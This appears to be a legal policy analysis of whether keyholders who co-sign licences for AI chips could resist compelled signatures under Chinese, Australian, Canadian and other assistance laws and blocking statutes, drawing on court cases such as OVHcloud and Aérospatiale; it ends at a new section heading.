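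According to the newspaper, Apple gave Chinese authorities no account contents in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect. In the three years after, it handed over the contents of an unknown number of accounts in nine cases and contested three requests. Nobody has published proof that officials used the keys without Apple, but the security experts the newspaper consulted thought Apple could do little to stop them.

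China's licensing and data storage rules, which Apple could discuss openly, brought the keys within reach of every assistance law in the table. No published intelligence order was involved. A chip manufacturer that wanted to keep selling in China could face the same demand for a signing key. The danger outside China would then depend on whether chips there accepted signatures made with that key.

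### TikTok and Nvidia

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in January 2025, relying on a congressional finding that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work and to give the government access to private data.

The TikTok ruling adds little to the dispute over Article 7, because the judges deferred to Congress and did not interpret Chinese law. The government had told the appeals court that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. Clarke had earlier studied several dozen American cases that depended on the quality of China's legal system, and found the judges poorly informed about that system and surprisingly unreceptive to criticism of it. The judges in the TikTok case accepted a risk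 that neither side could measure, and a court might do the same in a case about a Chinese compute keyholder.

China has shown the same suspicion of control functions that another government might use. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. It mentioned American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and American experts who said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

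Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. A manufacturer whose chips needed a licence to run could not make that claim. It would have to show the regulator how the licence worked and who could sign one, and might have to give China a say in the signing to sell there. The regulator cited the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, not the intelligence law. The exchange was public, perhaps because the government wanted Chinese buyers to hear it.

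### Secrecy, refusal and the missing numbers

The secrecy duty in Article 7 covers the "secrets" of intelligence work that a person knows. The law does not specify whether a request for help is itself a secret, when the duty ends, or whether the recipient may consult a lawyer. A cautious recipient would assume the strictest reading, because the Criminal Law normally sets five to ten years in prison for giving state secrets to people abroad. Especially serious cases can bring a life sentence, or the death penalty where the harm is particularly grave.

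In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for that offence. He had emailed a summary of a secret propaganda instruction to a website in the United States, and Yahoo gave the authorities information about his account. A keyholder who warned foreign colleagues about a secret order would be doing much the same thing as Shi.

Article 27 lets anyone report an intelligence agency that exceeds its powers, and forbids retaliation. It does not provide for a court hearing, a deadline or a pause in the duty to comply. Yang asked a partner at a Chinese law firm what would happen if Huawei refused a demand, and the lawyer answered that China "does not have such a litigation path".

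The fines in the table are small for a large company. Half a million yuan is about $70,000, less than a third of what Yahoo faced for each day of its refusal in 2008. The more serious consequences of refusing probably lie outside these laws. Clarke mentions Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who disappeared from public view for several months after criticising financial regulators, and other executives whose disappearances do not seem justified even under Chinese law.

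China publishes no count of requests under the National Intelligence Law, so nobody outside the government knows how often agencies make them, how many recipients object, or whether anyone has gone to prison for refusing. Even a published count might miss most of the cooperation, because a company that hopes for favourable treatment may help without a formal request. Article 12 also allows agencies to form working relationships with individuals and organisations, and Article 9 offers rewards for major contributions.

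### Which keyholders China can reach

Carlsson reads the duty as applying to Chinese citizens wherever they live. China does not recognise dual nationality, so it still treats an engineer who has acquired a Swedish passport without giving up Chinese citizenship as Chinese. Even giving up Chinese citizenship may not end the duty, since Chinese authorities claim that Gui Minhai, a bookseller and Swedish citizen whom they imprisoned, became Chinese again. An engineer in Stockholm can still refuse more easily than one in Shenzhen, unless the state can apply pressure through relatives or property in China.

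According to Carlsson, the law covers a foreign company's Chinese branch or subsidiary but not the parent company. Chinese employees there have their own duty as citizens, and NCSC (2023), a US counterintelligence agency, warned American firms that China's laws may compel them to assist. The parent may therefore never learn of a request made to an employee in China. If it does learn of one and orders the subsidiary to refuse, the order may conflict with Chinese rules against foreign jurisdiction, which the government expanded in April 2026, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network.

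The lawyers disagree most about whether the law covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Zhong Lun concluded that it does not, and China's vice foreign minister said in 2019 that Beijing asks its companies to obey local law abroad. Carlsson answers that nothing in the text excludes these subsidiaries, and that a parent can instruct its subsidiary or replace its managers with Chinese citizens. Pressure alone can make a keyholder cooperate, so Clarke's distinction between jurisdiction and pressure matters here. He doubts that China has legal authority over the sale of ByteDance's subsidiary, because ByteDance is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but he has no doubt that China can put pressure on a company that operates in China.

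Companies can limit what a local office can hand over. Clarke describes how the American law firm Latham & Watkins cut its Hong Kong lawyers off from its servers in the United States, presumably so that nobody could use the office to reach clients' files. A chip manufacturer could likewise sell and repair chips in China while keeping its signing key, and everyone authorised to use it, elsewhere.

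Suppose three of five keyholders must sign each licence. The five are a Chinese cloud company, its subsidiary in Singapore, the Shanghai subsidiary of an American chip manufacturer, a Chinese professor living in Zurich, and a German auditing institute. They are spread across four countries, but China can pressure the first three through people and businesses on its own territory, which is enough to force an approval or block one. If the manufacturer moves its key to California, China would also have to pressure the professor to reach three, and the outcome may depend on whether he has family in China.

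## Australia's assistance law and its ban on systemic weaknesses

Unlike the assistance laws described so far, Australia's forbids the government to order changes that weaken security for everyone. The Assistance and Access Act 2018 gave police and intelligence agencies three ways to get technical help from companies, but banned any demand that would build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or authentication. If the ban works, a keyholder in Australia could refuse the worst orders on legal grounds alone.

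The rules are in Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). This section describes the law as of 28 March 2025. The Register lists a newer version dated 31 October 2025, so a keyholder should check for amendments.

### One request and two notices

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice (TCN) |
|---|---|---|---|
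| Who issues it | The head of ASIO (the domestic security service), the foreign intelligence service, the signals agency, or a police, crime or anti-corruption agency | The head of ASIO, or of a police, crime or anti-corruption agency | The Attorney-General, at the request of ASIO or one of the other agencies that can issue assistance notices |
| What it can do | Ask for help, including new abilities | Require help that the company can already give | Require the company to build a new ability, or to help |
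| Approval | None | The federal police commissioner, for state agencies only | The communications minister |
| Duration if no date is set | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Refusing | No penalty | Civil fine | Civil fine |
| Revealing it | Up to 5 years in prison | Up to 5 years in prison | Up to 5 years in prison |

Under the Act, a notice can require a company to remove protection that the company itself applied, use or install software, modify a service, or help an agency reach a device. It can also require the company to help conceal a covert operation, though not by lying. The help must serve national security or the enforcement of laws against crimes that carry at least three years in prison. A notice cannot replace a warrant, but it can require a company to help carry one out. A TCN cannot require a company to build the ability to remove encryption or authentication.

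No judge approves any of the three. Before giving a TCN, the Attorney-General must normally allow the company 28 days to respond. The company can also ask for an assessment by a retired judge and a technical expert with security clearance. They must give most weight to whether the notice would create a systemic weakness. The Attorney-General must consider their report but does not have to follow it. A company cannot ask for this assessment of an assistance notice.

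The maximum fine for refusing an order is 47,619 penalty units for a company and 238 for an individual, or about A$15.7 million and A$78,500 at the rate of A$330 per unit set in November 2024. Telephone carriers face separate penalties. A recipient risks a heavier penalty for revealing the order than for refusing it, as with the British orders to disclose keys.

### The gag and the published count

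The gag also covers voluntary requests and has no end date. A keyholder that turns down ASIO's request therefore cannot warn the others that ASIO is collecting signatures. It can still talk to a lawyer, take part in court proceedings, and complain to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversee the agencies.

A company may also publish how many of each instrument it has received over a period of at least six months. A large cloud company would reveal little by doing so, but a body that only signs chip licences would reveal a great deal if its total of assistance notices rose from zero to one. The Act, read literally, sets a minimum length for the period but doesn't limit how often the company may publish. A keyholder could post a total for the past six months every morning, and the other keyholders would know about a notice within a day. Prosecutors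 might treat that as a way round the gag, and no published case settles the question.

### Who counts as a provider

The law applies to any "designated communications provider", a term it defines in 15 categories. One category covers companies that make or supply "data processing devices" for use in Australia, which includes makers of AI chips. Another covers anyone whose service is "ancillary or incidental" to an online service with at least one user in Australia. A body that signs licences on an offline laptop, for chips that run a chatbot with Australian users, could fit that description. If the body argued that it runs no communications system, its argument would be much weaker than in Britain.

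An individual keyholder can be a provider too, and police can separately get an order from a magistrate for help with a device.

### Taking the definitions apart

Section 317ZG cancels any request or notice to the extent that it would make a company build a systemic weakness or systemic vulnerability into a "form of electronic protection", which includes authentication as well as encryption. A notice also cannot stop a company from repairing such a weakness. The Act gives "systemic weakness" and "systemic vulnerability" the same definition. Four tests determine whether a demand is banned.

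1. *Does the weakness affect "a whole class of technology"?* The Act does not define a class. It could mean every AI chip, one model of chip, or one version of its firmware.
2. *Is the weakness limited to "target technologies" connected with a particular person?* If so, it is not systemic. A target technology can be a particular device, service or software update that the person uses or is likely to use, even indirectly. The agency need not know who the person is.
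3. *Would a targeted weakness endanger anyone else's information?* If it creates a "material risk" that an unauthorised third party could get at that information, the ban applies after all.
4. *Does the demand create a new way to decrypt, or make "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective"?* The Act expressly includes both in the ban.

### Signing one licence

Suppose ASIO has a warrant to examine an AI model in a Sydney data centre. The chips decrypt the model only while they have a valid licence, which three of five keyholders must sign. ASIO gives three of them assistance notices, because each can already use its signing equipment and ASIO needs it to do so only once.

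The ban on systemic weaknesses does not help the keyholders. The notices have not built a weakness into anything, because the chips still check the three signatures as usual. The licence works in one data centre and doesn't expose anyone else's data. A keyholder could argue that authentication becomes less effective everywhere if nobody can trust a signature to be voluntary. ASIO would answer that signatures could only ever prove which keys signed, and that they still do.

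A keyholder has better arguments against an order to license a new training run. The help must be for an agency's own work, so the keyholder can raise the same objection as under the British and American surveillance laws. The agency must also consider the order reasonable and proportionate. Both limits apply to any order, and the agency is the first to judge whether they are met.

### Adding a second signing key to every chip

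Suppose instead that the Attorney-General orders a manufacturer to send out firmware that makes all its chips accept a second signing key held by ASIO. The ban applies most clearly here. The change affects a whole class of technology on any reading, is not limited to one person's devices, and weakens authentication on every chip because anyone who steals the second key can approve anything. The notice would have no legal effect.

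The Attorney-General could try a narrower order, such as one for firmware that accepts the second key only on chips with listed serial numbers. The software the FBI sought from Apple in 2016 was similarly meant to run on a single iPhone. If one customer uses all the listed chips, they are target technologies and the order may well be lawful. If hundreds of customers share them, the manufacturer can argue that the second key puts the other customers' data at material risk. Like Apple, it could also argue that the firmware might leak.

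The ban on preventing repairs helps a keyholder whose key has been stolen. A stolen key that every chip accepts is a weakness in authentication, so a notice cannot forbid the keyholders from retiring it. Raising the threshold from three signatures to four is less clearly a repair, because nothing was broken.

### How often agencies have used the powers

Police and crime agencies made 58 voluntary requests and issued no compulsory notices in 2024–25, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026). New South Wales police made 43 of the requests, and 23 of the 58 concerned homicide and related offences. In 2023–24, agencies made 60 requests and the federal police issued two assistance notices. Until then, only the New South Wales police had used the compulsory powers, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption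 powers to order technical assistance*. Agencies made 66 requests and issued no notices in 2022–23, and they used the powers 30 times in 2021–22 (InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases*). No technical capability notice (TCN) was issued on behalf of these agencies in any of the last three years.

These figures leave out ASIO. Its director-general, Mike Burgess, warned in 2024 that he was prepared to use the compulsory powers on companies that would not help with encrypted chats, but the public cannot tell from the annual report whether he has.

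Anyone who complies with a voluntary request is immune from civil claims over it, much like a company that complies with a Section 702 directive. This immunity gives companies a reason to agree, and the threat of a notice may also persuade some. Few disputes reach a court, and no published judgment appears to interpret "systemic weakness".

### What the reviewers found

James Renwick reported on the Act in 2020 as Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews Australia's security laws. He recommended moving the power to authorise compulsory notices from agency heads and ministers to a new tribunal division headed by a retired judge. He also wanted to drop the term "systemic vulnerability", which he thought added nothing to "systemic weakness". The 2025 text of the Act contains neither change. The parliamentary intelligence committee also reviewed the law and broadly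 endorsed the powers in 2021.

The Ombudsman's inspections suggest why independent approval might matter. Before making a request, the agency head must consider whether it is reasonable, proportionate and feasible. New South Wales police often just signed and dated the applying officer's form, which already had the boxes for these considerations ticked (InnovationAus' *‘Sloppy’ cops flout tech surveillance laws*). The federal and Queensland police made requests when they already had the access they needed (iTnews' *Police agencies duplicate technical requests to comms providers*). Cyber Daily reported that several agencies often asked companies for the same help, perhaps because secrecy rules kept them from learning about each other's requests. The Ombudsman counted 69 requests in 2023–24, nine more than the annual report listed.

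If a police force marks notices as proportionate in advance, it may treat the question of systemic weakness the same way. Unlike a lack of proportionality, a systemic weakness makes a notice ineffective even if the agency overlooked it, but someone still has to identify the weakness.

### Canada's bills

Canada has tried to write a similar limit. The government first put its lawful-access powers into Bill C-2, a border bill of June 2025. After an outcry over access without warrants, it removed them and reintroduced them in March 2026 as a separate bill, C-22, according to Mondaq's *Bill C‑22*. The House of Commons passed C-22 on 18 June. The Senate gave it a second reading on 22 October and sent it to its national security committee, but had not given it a third reading by 7 November, according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026).

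Part 2 of Canada's Bill C-22 would let the government require "core providers" to build and maintain the ability to extract data for the authorities, and a minister could impose the same duties on other electronic service providers. Geist (2026), in *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?*, reads that category as covering almost anyone who offers a digital service, which would include an online licence server. The minister would need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, a safeguard that has no equivalent in Australia. But a provider would generally have to keep the order confidential, and Geist (2026), in *A Tale of Two Bills*, counts this secrecy among the problems that the redraft did not solve. The House did cut the maximum period for storing metadata, a controversial duty, from a year to six months (The Dispute Index, *Canada Bill C-22*, 2026).

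Canada's bill, as introduced, excuses a provider from a duty that would require it to introduce a systemic vulnerability or leave one unrepaired. It defines a systemic vulnerability as a weakness in electronic protections that creates "a substantial risk" that someone with no right or authority will access secure information. The weakness need not affect a whole class of technology, so a serious one in a single company's product could count. But the bill lacks Australia's express rule against making authentication less effective. If the Canadian government ordered a manufacturer to add a second signing key to all its chips, it could argue that officials would guard the key well enough that the risk of unauthorised access was not substantial. Neither country's limit would block an order to sign one licence.

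Officials say Canada's Bill C-22 does not require backdoors, because a provider may decline any requirement that would create a systemic vulnerability. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, call the result "backdoors by another name". Some companies don't want to rely on the safeguard either. Signal, the encrypted messenger, has said it would leave Canada rather than comply, according to Geist (2026), in *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster*, and the body that would oversee the powers has said it lacks the access it needs to oversee them.

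### When only the recipient can object

Both countries rely mainly on the recipient to invoke the limit. In Australia, the Inspector-General or the Ombudsman must be told of each notice within seven days and can inspect it, but the notice is still valid if they are not told. A company that thinks a notice goes too far can refuse to comply and defend itself if the government seeks a fine, or it can go to court first. A large chip manufacturer could afford to do either if ordered to add a second key to all its chips, and it would probably win. A small licensing body might sign rather than risk a A$15.7 million fine by relying on four untested definitions.

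A recipient that doesn't object is a bigger problem. It may want government contracts or agree with the agency's aims, and the law covers its reasonable costs and protects it from lawsuits. The limit is meant to protect the other keyholders and the chips' owners, but they cannot invoke it because they don't know about the order. British campaigners could sue over the notice to Apple only because it had leaked.

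Firmware for every chip is hard to hide because thousands of owners receive it and any of them can examine it, whereas a single licence goes to one data centre and looks like any other. The ban is therefore strongest against orders that outsiders might detect anyway, and it doesn't cover the forced signatures that threshold control is supposed to prevent. Britain's exclusion for signature-only keys is more useful to a licence signer. A limit written for compute keyholders would have to explicitly forbid compelled signatures and let someone other than the order's recipient object.

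## Blocking statutes as a ground for refusing a foreign order

Australia and Canada wrote limits into their own assistance laws. A blocking statute can provide a different defence, because it forbids the people and companies under it to comply with certain demands of foreign states. They can argue to a foreign court that obeying would be an offence at home, and that the court should ask their government for help instead. The argument works only if the foreign court gives weight to the home law, and American courts have often ordered companies to comply anyway.

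### The main statutes

Most blocking statutes still allow a company to hand over evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty. One state asks another to collect the evidence, and the company then obeys an order from its own authorities.

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum penalty | Lawful way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2271/96 | Complying with listed American sanctions on Cuba and Iran | Set by each member state; €500,000 in Germany | Permission from the European Commission |
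| France: Law 68-678 of 1968 | Giving foreign authorities economic or technical information that could harm French interests, or collecting such information as evidence for foreign proceedings | 6 months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for a company | A treaty request |
| GDPR, Article 48 | Disclosing personal data merely because a foreign court or agency orders it | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A treaty, or another ground for transfer in the GDPR |
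| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Cloud companies giving foreign governments non-personal data held in the EU, if that conflicts with EU or national law | Set by each member state | A treaty, or a foreign procedure with listed safeguards |
| China: Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement | 5 million yuan, or 500,000 for the managers responsible | Approval from the Chinese authorities |
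| China: State Council Decree 835 (2026) | Carrying out foreign measures that China has declared improper, or helping to | Fines of unstated size, and limits on trade, data transfers and travel | Permission from the Chinese state |
| United States: Stored Communications Act | Giving foreign governments the content of customers' communications | Damages, normally at least $1,000 per victim | A CLOUD Act agreement |

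Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the EU regulation also denies any effect in the EU to foreign rulings based on the listed sanctions, and lets European companies claim damages. The regulation's ban on complying with listed laws covers deliberate omissions as well as acts, so a European keyholder that withheld a signature to comply with a listed law would break the ban. But the list does not include Section 702, the British and Australian acts, or any other law on compelled assistance.

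The Commission can add a law to the blocking statute's list without a positive vote from the member states or the European Parliament (Social Europe, *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*). It has hesitated to do so even in a very public case, so a small licensing body could hardly expect faster help. On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, but licensed certain services to it until 7 April 2027. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged the Commission to act before the licence expires. The Commission would only confirm that the statute "still remains on the table" (Anews, *EU weighs activating blocking statute to protect ICC from US sanctions*, 2026). In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, treated the statute as a last resort (Yeni Şafak, *EU's Kallas backs ICC amid US tensions, says court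 targets war crimes*, 2026). The Parliament voted 438 to 168 to adopt a report calling for its use (The Brussels Times, *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure*, 2026). On 2 December the EU had still announced no concrete protection (Infobae, *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”*, 2026).

France's blocking statute arose from a dispute over American inquiries into shipping companies. Parliament extended it in 1980 to cover evidence for foreign lawsuits. Since 2022, a company that receives a foreign request has had to report it to SISSE, the government's economic security office, which has a month to advise whether the law applies.

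Under China's Data Security Law, the maximum fine for giving data to foreign investigators without approval is ten times the maximum for withholding data from Chinese investigators (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2021). The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law does not name the authority that gives approval.

Decree 835, which Premier Li Qiang signed on 13 April 2026, covers much more than data. The justice authorities can declare a foreign measure improper, after which no organisation or individual may "execute or assist in executing" it, in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026). Officials can inspect premises and copy documents to find out who has complied. A Chinese company harmed by someone's compliance can sue the complying party in a Chinese court, according to Reed Smith's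 *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

China's older blocking rules, from January 2021, cover only foreign measures that restrict Chinese trade with third countries (Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*). The commerce ministry used them on 2 May 2026 to forbid Chinese citizens and companies to comply with American sanctions on five refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil.

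### American law and the CLOUD Act agreements

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that serve the public from disclosing the content of customers' messages and files unless an exception applies, and a foreign court order is not an exception. The CLOUD Act of 2018 added an exception for orders from countries that have an agreement with the United States. The British agreement took effect in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024. Police in those countries can send certain orders directly to an American company, but may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

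The CLOUD Act also confirmed that American authorities can demand data in a provider's "possession, custody or control" wherever the provider stores it. Two French lawyers therefore argue in LeMagIT's *Données hébergées en Europe* that storing data in Europe protects it very little if an American company controls it.

These rules probably could not have stopped the British notice to Apple that the US government objected to in 2025. The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosing data, but the notice required Apple to be able to disclose it. The CLOUD Act doesn't settle the question either, because agreements under it cannot require companies to be able to decrypt data or prevent them from decrypting it. In theory, Apple could have had to build the access and then refuse to use it on Americans' data.

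### How courts weigh the two laws

In the leading American case, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign blocking statute doesn't take away an American court's power to order evidence from a party before it. People injured when a French aircraft crashed in Iowa in 1980 had sued its makers, two companies owned by the French state, and demanded documents. The makers answered that French law made it a crime to supply the documents except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on collecting evidence abroad. The Court held that American courts need not use the treaty first.

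Judges must still consider comity, the respect that one state's courts owe to another state's laws and interests. The Supreme Court listed five factors:

1. how important the information is to the case;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether the information is available some other way;
5. how far refusal would harm American interests, and how far compliance would harm those of the country where the information is.

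Lower courts also consider the hardship to the company, including the penalties it would face at home, and whether it has acted in good faith. A demand for one signature on one licence is very specific, and if the chips need that keyholder's signature, it may also be unavailable elsewhere. Specificity and the lack of an alternative source would both count against the keyholder, which would have to rely on the interests of its own country.

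The D.C. Circuit applied this test to three Chinese banks in 2019. American prosecutors wanted records of a Hong Kong company suspected of moving money for North Korea, and the banks argued that Chinese law required the request to go through the treaty between the two governments. China's Ministry of Justice supported them. The appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against each bank. It thought the treaty was unlikely to produce the records, given China's earlier responses, and saw little sign that China would punish the banks severely. It also gave heavy weight to the American national security interest in countering North Korea's weapons programme. A government that wanted a keyholder's signature for a military training run would claim a similar interest.

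European judges have to enforce the blocking law. After the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled its phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran's German branch without giving a reason. The Telekom group made about half its turnover in the United States. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law's ban on obeying the sanctions applies even if no American official has asked the company to comply. If the evidence suggests at first sight that a company was obeying the sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason.

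That rule would help in a forced block, because a keyholder that stopped signing just after a listed law came into effect would have to explain why. But the judges added that a national court must weigh the company's likely losses before it reverses a cancellation, and should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission. A firm with a lot of American business may therefore be treated leniently even in Europe.

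### Canada's order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud is a French cloud company with a subsidiary and data centres in Canada. On 19 April 2024 a Canadian court ordered the parent and the subsidiary to give the federal police account data linked to four internet addresses in a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. The police did not ask for the content of any communications.

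The parent company replied that it had no presence in Canada and that French law forbade it to comply. France offered to handle a treaty request quickly. On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, she held that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group operates worldwide and offers services there, although court documents showed that the subsidiary had no technical means of reaching the data.

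According to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer's account on privacylawyer.ca, the judge accepted SISSE's statement that the French law applied but found no "real risk" of prosecution because France rarely enforces it. She noted that courts elsewhere had treated the law as an "empty vessel". In her view, the police did not have to use the treaty, and national security outweighed comity.

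The lawyer objects that the precedent for "virtual presence" involved Craigslist, an advertising site that had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, and that a subsidiary does not control its parent. These are good objections, especially since France had offered another way to get the same data. He is also right that a rarely enforced law is still a law, but that does not settle the question of hardship, for which a judge has to predict what will happen to the company.

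OVHcloud did not produce the data. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* (Boero, 2026) described the prosecution as only a threat, but the company's own statement is better evidence. OVHcloud says it will contest the charges, and no verdict is publicly known. It also says French authorities would process a treaty request within weeks. The charges came 27 months after the order.

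The ruling also weakens a precaution that a compute keyholder might take. A European licensing body could set up a separate company for its Canadian customers and keep its signing key at home, as OVHcloud did with its data. Under Judge Perkins-McVey's reasoning, a shared website and brand might be enough to give Canadian courts jurisdiction over the parent company. A paper prepared for Canada's Treasury Board similarly warned in February 2026 that using a Canadian supplier would not guarantee that government data was outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts (Castanet's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts*).

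### The penalties on each side

A company caught between two laws will usually compare the cost of breaking each. In Canada, failing to comply with a production order carries a fine of up to C$250,000 (roughly €150,000), and a company convicted of obstruction on indictment faces a fine with no fixed limit. The maximum fine for a company under France's blocking statute is €90,000, which the Chinese banks' daily fines would have exceeded by the third day. Even China's maximum of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) equals only two weeks of those fines.

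The gap between foreign and domestic penalties is wider for sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling payments that American sanctions prohibited. A German company that obeys American sanctions on Iran risks a fine of up to €500,000 in Germany.

The GDPR is the only European law whose fines are as large as American ones. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where the government could obtain it under surveillance laws such as Section 702. But that fine was for routine transfers, and no company is publicly known to have been fined under Article 48 for obeying a foreign order.

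France has rarely enforced its 1968 law either. The only well-known conviction dates from 2007, when the country's highest criminal court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had approached a French company director for information to use in an American lawsuit. The lawyer was gathering evidence for someone else, whereas a company that hands over documents under threat of contempt is itself a victim of foreign pressure, so prosecutors have much less reason to charge it. *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief by the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, finds that EU states have also seldom applied the European regulation, and have done so in different ways.

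Foreign judges give blocking statutes little weight because they don't expect companies to be prosecuted for breaking them. Companies then comply with the foreign orders, their governments don't prosecute, and the next judge has one more reason to expect the same. France's 2022 reform was meant to give companies official letters that judges would believe. In the OVHcloud case, the judge accepted the letter's account of the law but doubted that the law would be enforced.

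Social Europe expects the EU regulation to work better for the International Criminal Court than it did for Iran, because a caterer or electricity supplier in The Hague has less to lose in the United States than a bank does. By the same reasoning, a blocking statute would suit a small keyholder with no American business, but the United States already has little leverage over such a keyholder.

### When the keyholder may not tell its own government

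In every court case described so far, the company's own government knew about the demand. Blocking statutes depend on that knowledge, which a secret order would prevent. The EU regulation gives companies 30 days to inform the Commission when a listed law affects their interests, and China's 2021 rules set a similar deadline. French companies must tell SISSE without delay. Under the EU Data Act, a cloud company must warn the customer before it hands over data, unless the request is for law enforcement and a warning would undermine it.

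A gag can forbid a keyholder from reporting a foreign order under a blocking statute. Suppose that a French citizen living in London holds a share of a decryption key and receives a British section 49 notice with a secrecy requirement. If she reports it to SISSE, the French agency that handles such reports, she risks up to five years in prison for tipping-off. If she keeps quiet and complies, she may break a French law with a maximum sentence of six months, but France will probably never find out, so nearly anyone in her position would keep quiet.

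A gagged keyholder can still raise French law before a British court without telling the French government, and a company with a Section 702 directive could do the same in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. But the gag deprives them of their best evidence, which is support from their own government. The Chinese banks had a ministry's support, and OVHcloud had SISSE's statement. A gagged keyholder can offer only an expert's opinion of what its government would think. It has to persuade the judge that France would prosecute a disclosure that France doesn't know about. Prosecution is unlikely if compliance stays secret, so the gag also weakens the claim of hardship.

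The state that issued the order can resolve the conflict by giving permission, as Britain did when it let Apple brief some senior American officials, but a keyholder cannot count on this.

The CLOUD Act contains a better model. When an American warrant seeks the content of communications belonging to a national or resident of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, the provider may tell a designated office in that country's government about the warrant, even if an American court has ordered secrecy. The provider may also ask the court to cancel the warrant because complying would break that country's law. Both rights exist only if the other country gives providers similar ones, and neither applies to Section 702 directives. Still, the provision shows that a state can keep an order secret from the target while letting an allied government know about it.

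### Would these laws cover a signature?

Legislators wrote these laws to control information and to resist sanctions, so few of them fit an order to sign a licence.

- Article 48 of the GDPR covers personal data, and a licence for chips normally contains none.
- The EU Data Act protects the data that cloud customers store. A decryption share that opens a customer's model matters greatly to that protection. A signature on someone else's training run does not.
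- France's rule on evidence doesn't apply, because a licence proves nothing in a lawsuit. A demand for the signing key itself might fall under the older rule, which covers technical information whose disclosure could harm French sovereignty or security.
- China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which includes both a stored key and a signed licence. But Article 36 forbids only disclosure to foreign courts and law enforcement. If a foreign state orders a keyholder in Shanghai to send the licence directly to a data centre, it is doubtful that the article applies.

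The EU regulation and Decree 835 fit best because they forbid compliance in any form. Signing a licence because a listed or identified foreign law requires it would breach either of them. But both apply only after officials have publicly named the foreign measure. Officials can name a statute such as Section 702 in advance, but not a secret order they don't know about. The EU regulation also applies only to matters of trade or the movement of capital, and a licence for a commercial data centre would meet that condition more easily than one for a military laboratory.

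### What a statute for keyholders would need

A law written for compute keyholders would have to name the relevant acts, which are signing, withholding a signature, surrendering or using a key, and changing the firmware or the list of signers. It should cover every foreign order to do any of them, even if no ministry has listed it. Otherwise a keyholder could invoke the law only against measures that its government already knew about.

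The blocking statute's penalties would have to approach those for defying the foreign order, and prosecutors should have little freedom to drop cases, since foreign judges look at the record of enforcement. Severe penalties are unfair to an individual whom a foreign state is threatening with prison. A fairer law would punish the organisation, allow a defence of personal duress, and require the keyholder to report any compelled signature as soon as it is safe. A government could also promise to reimburse the fines its keyholder incurs abroad, which would make refusal affordable. A foreign judge might also take the promise as evidence that the government is serious about the statute.

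One country's law cannot lift another country's gag order. The states that set up a shared lock would have to agree, as in the CLOUD Act's exception, that a keyholder may always tell a designated office in its own country about an order concerning its key. They would probably resist extending this to intelligence orders, which matter most.

A blocking statute would still leave the keyholder's own government free to demand the signature that the foreign order sought. Decree 835 allows a Chinese company to carry out a foreign measure if the state approves, so the state decides whether the company complies. France could likewise protect a keyholder in Paris from a US order and then order it to sign under French law. To prevent that, the statute would have to bind the state that passed it, and the other participants in the lock would need notice before the legislature could repeal it.

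## Shared control that has met official demands

A keyholder protected by a blocking statute still depends on a friendly government, so designers may prefer to spread control over several countries. Groups already share control over money, payment records and part of the internet, and courts and governments have tested some of these arrangements.

A state can target the people who hold the keys, the organisation that runs the system, the place where it is located or the equipment itself. Choosing keyholders of different nationalities only helps if the state needs their cooperation, which it does not if one company can act without them or one building contains everything needed to sign.

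### Oasis and the stolen coins

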